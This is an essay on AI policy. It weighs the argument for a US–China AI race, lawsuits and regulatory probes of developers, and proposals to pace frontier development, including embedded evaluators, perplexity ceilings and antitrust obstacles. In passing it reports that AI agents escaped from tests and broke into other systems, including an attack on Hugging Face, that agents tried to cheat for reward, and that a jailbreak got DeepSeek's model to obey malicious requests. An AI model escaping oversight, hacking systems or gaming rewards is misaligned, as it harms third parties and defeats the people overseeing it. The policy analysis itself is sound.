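Arbel and Tokson propose that the United States aim to sell the safest and most reliable AI as well as the most capable. If customers prefer safe products, regulation could strengthen American companies abroad.

But buyers can rarely tell how safe a model is. The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose a safe model is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $75 to provide, while an unsafe one is worth $60 and costs $50. If half the models are safe and nobody can tell which, buyers will pay about $80. Careful developers then make $5 per sale and careless ones $30, so more developers become careless. Once only a quarter of the models are safe, buyers will pay $70 and careful developers lose money. If a trustworthy audit shows buyers which models are safe, careful developers can make $25 per sale and careless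 ones only $10.

An audit of this kind would make regulation good for business only where it covers dangers that buyers care about, which excludes most harm to third parties. Many users also seem to care more about price and the freedom to download a model than about security. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless risen by almost 1,000% since January. The agency was comparing its own country's products with a rival's, which may have influenced its findings.

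### Lawsuits and investigations under existing law

Opponents of regulation have used the race argument to stop new laws, but officials have continued to enforce existing laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI could argue that its precautions were normal for an industry under intense pressure. American courts have long treated this as a weak defence against negligence claims. In a 1932 case about the tugboat T.J. Hooper, a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the court held the tugs' owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable for skipping a cheap safeguard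 even if all its rivals did too.

The FTC has also used existing law to investigate AI developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. In July, the FTC also proposed treating some state AI laws as void. The proposal and the investigation are compatible if the agency aims to keep control in Washington, but together they do not fit a policy of leaving developers alone so that they can beat China.

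The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption protects such tests. A fine would probably provoke Washington, since Vance has already complained in Paris about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

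Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and their results are hard to predict. Companies can also be sued for caution, as several developers were when subscribers alleged that they had agreed to slow down. A statute that specified which tests were sufficient might therefore burden developers less than a series of suits and investigations.

### How talk of a race could create one

The sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 with the example of a healthy bank. Depositors believe a rumour that it will fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race can work in the same way:

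1. American officials announce that the country must win a race, and they cut rules or spend more in order to win it.
2. Chinese officials can't be sure what the Americans intend, and conclude that they want dominance.
3. China speeds up its own programme and hides more of it.
4. American officials take this as proof that they were right, and people who doubted the race lose influence.
5. Each new round of spending gives both sides more evidence that the race is real.

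In 2018, when it was less clear that any race was under way, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could spread insecurity and discourage cooperation even if nobody raced. They added that if states did race, they might neglect safety, and a winner's power over everyone else could also be dangerous. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more narrowly that although the United States and China do compete in AI, American policy based on a mistaken belief that China is sprinting to superintelligence could start such a race.

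Whether words can have this effect depends on which game the two states are playing. Suppose that in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stag hunt, hostile speeches led one state to put the chance that its rival will be cautious at 30% instead of 50%. Racing would become that state's better choice, by 1.6 points to 1.5, even though the technology hadn't changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, words can't make racing more likely, because both states race anyway.

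Experiments show that a name can change behaviour. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma. About two thirds cooperated at first when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about a third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect, which disappeared when the second player could see the first player's move. The name had apparently changed what players expected of each other, and the argument about AI depends on the same mechanism. The effect on governments may be smaller, because they have more information than these players and much more at stake.

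The evidence from AI policy is less clear. Within the United States, officials regularly cite the race as their reason for removing rules, and Hegseth cites it as a reason to accept imperfect alignment. But the Trump administration has also cut regulation in industries where nobody talks of such a race, so it might have done the same here with a different justification. Between countries, it is hard to separate the effects of rhetoric from the effects of policy. China's drive for self-reliance in chips grew after American export controls, which would have alarmed Beijing whatever rhetoric accompanied them. When Amodei said in September that a slowdown should preserve the American lead, China's foreign ministry called such rhetoric "fear-mongering", as Chen reports. The response shows that Beijing pays attention to American rhetoric, but not that it changed its plans as a result.

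The events of autumn 2026 count against the strongest version of the theory. Arbel and Tokson write that cooperation on safety and international agreements are inconceivable as long as the only question is who finishes first. Yet Trump and Xi agreed on the incident alert system in September, the same month Trump insisted that whoever wins AI wins. Talk of a race evidently does not rule out limited cooperation, although it may have kept the agreement modest. Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

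Critics of the theory reply that the rivalry would exist whatever anyone called it. The United States and China both want military power and foreign markets, they disagree over Taiwan, and China had ambitious plans for its technology industries before most American politicians had heard of an AI race. Companies would compete for customers too. This is a good answer to the claim that talk created the whole competition, but a weaker one to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is concerned about the belief in a sprint to superintelligence. Believing that the other side is about to win everything might give a government a reason to risk losing control of its AI, while trade and military rivalry alone do not.

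### Who gains from the argument

Developers gain most directly from this argument. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "convenient alibi" for companies that neglect safety. In August 2024, OpenAI used a version of the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes. It warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and argued that protecting America's AI edge called for federal rules. In March 2025, the company asked the White House for relief from state laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Military contractors and defence officials can use the same argument to ask for larger budgets.

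But supporters of regulation also have interests. By September 2026 leading developers were asking for federal oversight, and Vance said their push felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). Vance did not explain what the companies hoped to gain, but a large developer can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor. The Chinese government would benefit if American developers slowed down and its own did not.

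None of this shows whether the race argument is correct, since people can profit from a true claim. But those who make the argument are more likely to be sincere if they still follow it when it costs them money. A chip company that opposes safety rules because of China, but wants to sell China its best chips, is not putting the American lead first. Anthropic's support for chip controls is weak evidence of sincerity, because the controls hold back its competitors. Its decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies under Chinese ownership is better evidence. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

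## Proposals to slow down together

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers began asking for limits that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. They call this pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development.

### How pacing is meant to work

Pacing would control the speed of AI development rather than stop it for a time, as a pause would. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening the curve of an epidemic, with developers slowing down when institutions cannot keep up and speeding up when they can. He thinks stopping and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would bring and opponents attack rules nobody has proposed.

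Pacing is supposed to remove the racing incentive. A developer that slows down alone loses its place, but if all developers slow down equally, nobody overtakes anybody. Suppose developer A's best model scores 174 on Epoch's capabilities index and developer B's scores 169. Each gains 1.9 points a month, which was the pace of the frontier between March and November 2026. After six months, the scores would be:

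| Rule | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 185.4 | 180.4 | 5 |
| Only A halves its pace | 179.7 | 180.4 | −0.7 |
| Both halve their pace | 179.7 | 174.7 | 5 |
| Neither may go above 180 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

If A and B both halve their pace, A keeps its lead, and both have twice as long to study each level of capability before they reach the next. If they instead accept a ceiling of 180, A reaches it after about three months and has to wait, while B catches up in the sixth month. Leaders therefore have reason to prefer speed limits and followers to prefer ceilings, which makes it harder for them to agree on a rule.

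Neither kind of limit removes the temptation to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the case for racing, a player whose rival is cautious gets 4 points for racing and 3 for caution. A player whose rival races gets 2 for racing and 0 for caution. A fine of 1.5 points for racing would make caution better against a cautious rival, but racing would still be better against a rival who races. The fine has to be above 2 points to make caution better in both cases. An agreement therefore needs someone who can detect violations and punish them heavily.

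### The employee statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

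The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, and did not want a pause. Rivals can agree on this fairly easily because it does not yet require them to give anything up.

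Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the reasoning behind the statement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but consider it less clear how much this automation would speed up improvements in AI capabilities.

### Amodei's three steps

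Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because developers would have learned little about alignment from studying models that could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the attack on Hugging Face made him fear what more capable agents would do if they were just as misaligned. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argues that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

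His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and training and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
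3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also responded favourably to the essay.

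### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of AI companies met at the White House and adopted the Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the meeting. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The commitments are voluntary, but the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

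The accord covers how companies check their work but not how fast they work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive because he sees steps in it similar to his embedded evaluators. Audits could later help enforce a speed limit, so the accord may still be useful for pacing.

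### Five principles for a law

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes an American law based on five principles. Some of them resemble existing laws or voluntary company practices.

| Principle | Closest existing step |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | California and the EU require large developers to plan for severe risks |
| Testing and auditing | The EU can evaluate models; the signatories of the White House accord accept audits |
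| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun to work with them, and OpenAI has promised to |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days before it uses a much stronger model to build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

No law limits the speed of AI development, so a company that follows the last two principles does so at its own expense. They would also affect competition the most, because a speed limit determines when a developer can offer its next product, whereas a risk assessment requires money and staff.

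### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, asked developers to agree on capability levels that none of them would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he wants better monitoring tools to replace current ones, which mostly read a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to share methods of testing models and to check one another's safety claims.

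Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still value competition because it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored a limit.

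The yardstick would be perplexity, possibly along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 50% and 12.5% to the two tokens that actually came next. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the square root of 0.5 × 0.125, or 25%. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 80% and 20% would have a geometric mean of 40% and a perplexity of 2.5.

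*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects the next group of new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at OpenAI's pace until February 2026, but less than five months at its pace since then. If developers wanted to set the first limit before those abilities appear, they would have to agree on it soon.

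### Why Kaplan wants more than one yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss figures. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit.

Kaplan's figures add to the evidence that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3 (about 0.876 compared with 0.902), but it scored 137 on capability while o3 scored 149.

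A limit on loss would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way can sometimes get its reward by cheating, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. Lorica points to another problem in Kaplan's post: developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

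Developers could also manipulate the number through their choice of training data or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test contain that letter, and a developer trains its model to give each of them a probability of one in a million. Those tokens alone would raise the loss by about 0.13, which would hide ten months of progress at the recent pace while leaving the model almost as useful.

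Pachocki had admitted several weaknesses. Each developer measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but cannot tell which company is ahead. Nobody can work out from the loss what a model can do or which safeguard it needs. Nobody knows how close today's models are to the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly.

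Even so, a number is harder to dispute than a judgement. Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they would include a perplexity limit in a larger set of rules. Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and offers to share data with OpenAI. Three measures would be harder to manipulate than one, but the companies would have to agree on how to combine them.

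### How much advantage would a slowdown give up?

Amodei's main strategic claim is that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little advantage and may make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

Whether the claim is true depends mostly on what Chinese developers do meanwhile. Suppose models become dangerous at 25 points above today's best score, and the best Chinese model is 13 points behind. At 1.9 points a month, American developers would reach the dangerous level in about 13 months. If they slowed to 1 point a month, they would reach it in 25 months, gaining the extra year that Amodei wants. But Chinese developers who kept gaining 1.9 points a month would get there in 20 months, five months before the Americans. If they gained only 1.4 points a month, because they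 had fewer new American models to learn from, they would need 27 months and the Americans would stay just ahead. American companies that slow down alone would therefore keep their lead only if the slowdown is short or if China depends heavily on copying.

If China slowed down equally, it would not catch up, but a lead of the same length would be less useful to Americans who hope for a decisive strategic advantage. If AI doubled in capability every three months instead of every month, a six-month lead would make the leader four times as capable instead of 64 times. A slowdown that began before progress became that fast would prevent the enormous gap that makes a short lead look decisive. People who fear such a gap in anyone's hands therefore have a reason to slow down, but Amodei is asking people who want the United States to have that gap to give it up.

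A slowdown mild enough to require little sacrifice may achieve little. In Gan's model, halving research on capabilities gains only about four months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

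The comparison with missiles supports Amodei only in part. A country that can destroy its enemy with 1,000 missiles gains little from another 1,000, so both sides could accept a cap without feeling less safe. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point after which more capability stops mattering. The history of missile treaties also supports Kaplan's warning. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both then fitted more warheads to each missile.

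### Competition law

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

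The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. American law allows several companies to do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself, and four executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to anything. But if they did agree on a limit, safety might not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected that defence.

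Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thought OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Companies can do much of what they have promised without a waiver, since each can give evaluators access, publish its figures or delay a model on its own. Most of the competition lawyers and economists who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

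The risk of an antitrust suit is a serious obstacle to a private agreement to slow AI development. A law that set the same limit on the pace of development for every company would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. The government can also approve agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act, which protects companies that carry out a voluntary agreement under official supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

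### Checking compliance

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the largest banks. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the limits of this approach. Federal Reserve supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but did not make it correct them in time. Evaluators who can only observe and report would depend on a government, a board or the public to act on what they find.

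METR's study of Anthropic in October is the best test so far. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had secured the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public could not check the conclusions, but a regulator with the full report could. Confidential reports to a public body would therefore be better for enforcing a limit than redacted public reports.

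The evaluators would also need to know what to measure. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Computing power is probably the easiest of the three to verify, because there are records of chips and electricity use. But a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and some code, so a developer could keep to a limit on computing power and still make faster progress.

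Inspections between countries are even harder. Countries used satellites to count missile silos during the Cold War, and satellite images can now show where large data centres are, but not what the chips inside are computing.

### Developers outside an agreement

Any developer that stays outside an agreement can catch up with those inside it. In the example of two developers, B would overtake A within six months if A alone slowed down. The members would then have to either abandon the limit or keep to one that no longer protected anyone.

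Few companies can exploit this at present, because frontier models require enormous computing power. Governments could make membership a condition for buying the best chips or selling to public agencies. The members could also agree to raise the limit if an outsider came within a certain distance of it. This would protect them from being overtaken, but it would also let the least careful developer determine how fast they all move. The clause resembles OpenAI's policy of April 2025, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival is less careful.

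A fixed ceiling becomes less effective over time even if every large company respects it. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, more developers can reach the same level of capability, and some of them will publish their models for anyone to download. Pacing can delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but society has to use the delay to prepare for them.

### Agreement with China

ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement between governments is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and hardest to agree on a speed limit for AI systems that improve themselves.

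Agreements so far fall short of all these proposals. In September 2026 Trump received Xi Jinping on a state visit, and the two countries agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Such a channel can prevent one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it leaves each side free to develop whatever it likes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

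Chinese commentators object that slowing down would preserve American dominance. This is true of an equal speed limit, which would keep China 13 points behind in the earlier example. Amodei tells American readers that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he wants to keep chip controls in place during negotiations. These terms make the plan acceptable in Washington but unattractive in Beijing. China would have more reason to accept a ceiling, since it could catch up while the United States waited, but American officials who want to stay ahead would probably refuse.

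A bargain is still possible if both governments fear an accident more than they value their positions. The United States could also offer something in return, such as access to chips under inspection, although this would reduce its advantage. The governments could start with measures that do not affect who is ahead, such as protecting model weights from criminals.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

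These aims resemble the first three of Amodei's five principles and do not include a speed limit. The G20 decides by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations, so one unwilling government could weaken the text and any government could ignore it. A compact might still be useful for countries without frontier developers of their own, which have had little say in negotiations between Washington, Beijing and a few companies. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham puts international principles ahead of a British AI law. Long negotiations may leave Britain without either in the meantime.

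### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, replies that the companies are free to slow down on their own. Doing so would require no waiver, inspectors or treaty. Recent events give his argument some support. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Stanciuc reports that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

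Altman and Brockman reply that OpenAI's pause had "a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. Both companies slowed down temporarily and kept selling their existing models. These voluntary steps show that companies can be somewhat cautious and still compete, but the steps are much smaller than Amodei thinks necessary. Sacks's answer works best against companies that use the absence of a law as an excuse for doing nothing.

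Dave Karpf objects to the companies' role in writing the rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and thinks a few unregulated companies competing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes. He therefore does not want the industry to police itself, least of all led by the company that is winning. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the word "frontier" a moat, a barrier that protects the leading companies from competitors.

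Amodei can answer that he is asking for legislation, outside evaluators and government support, and that Anthropic would have to obey the same rules. But whatever his motives, an equal speed limit would also preserve Anthropic's lead. OpenAI, which Artificial Analysis ranked second in November, has proposed ceilings that would let a follower catch up, and Anthropic has objected to them. Kaplan's technical objections are sound, and Altman and Brockman may be just as sincere, but each company has so far favoured the kind of limit that would disadvantage it less.
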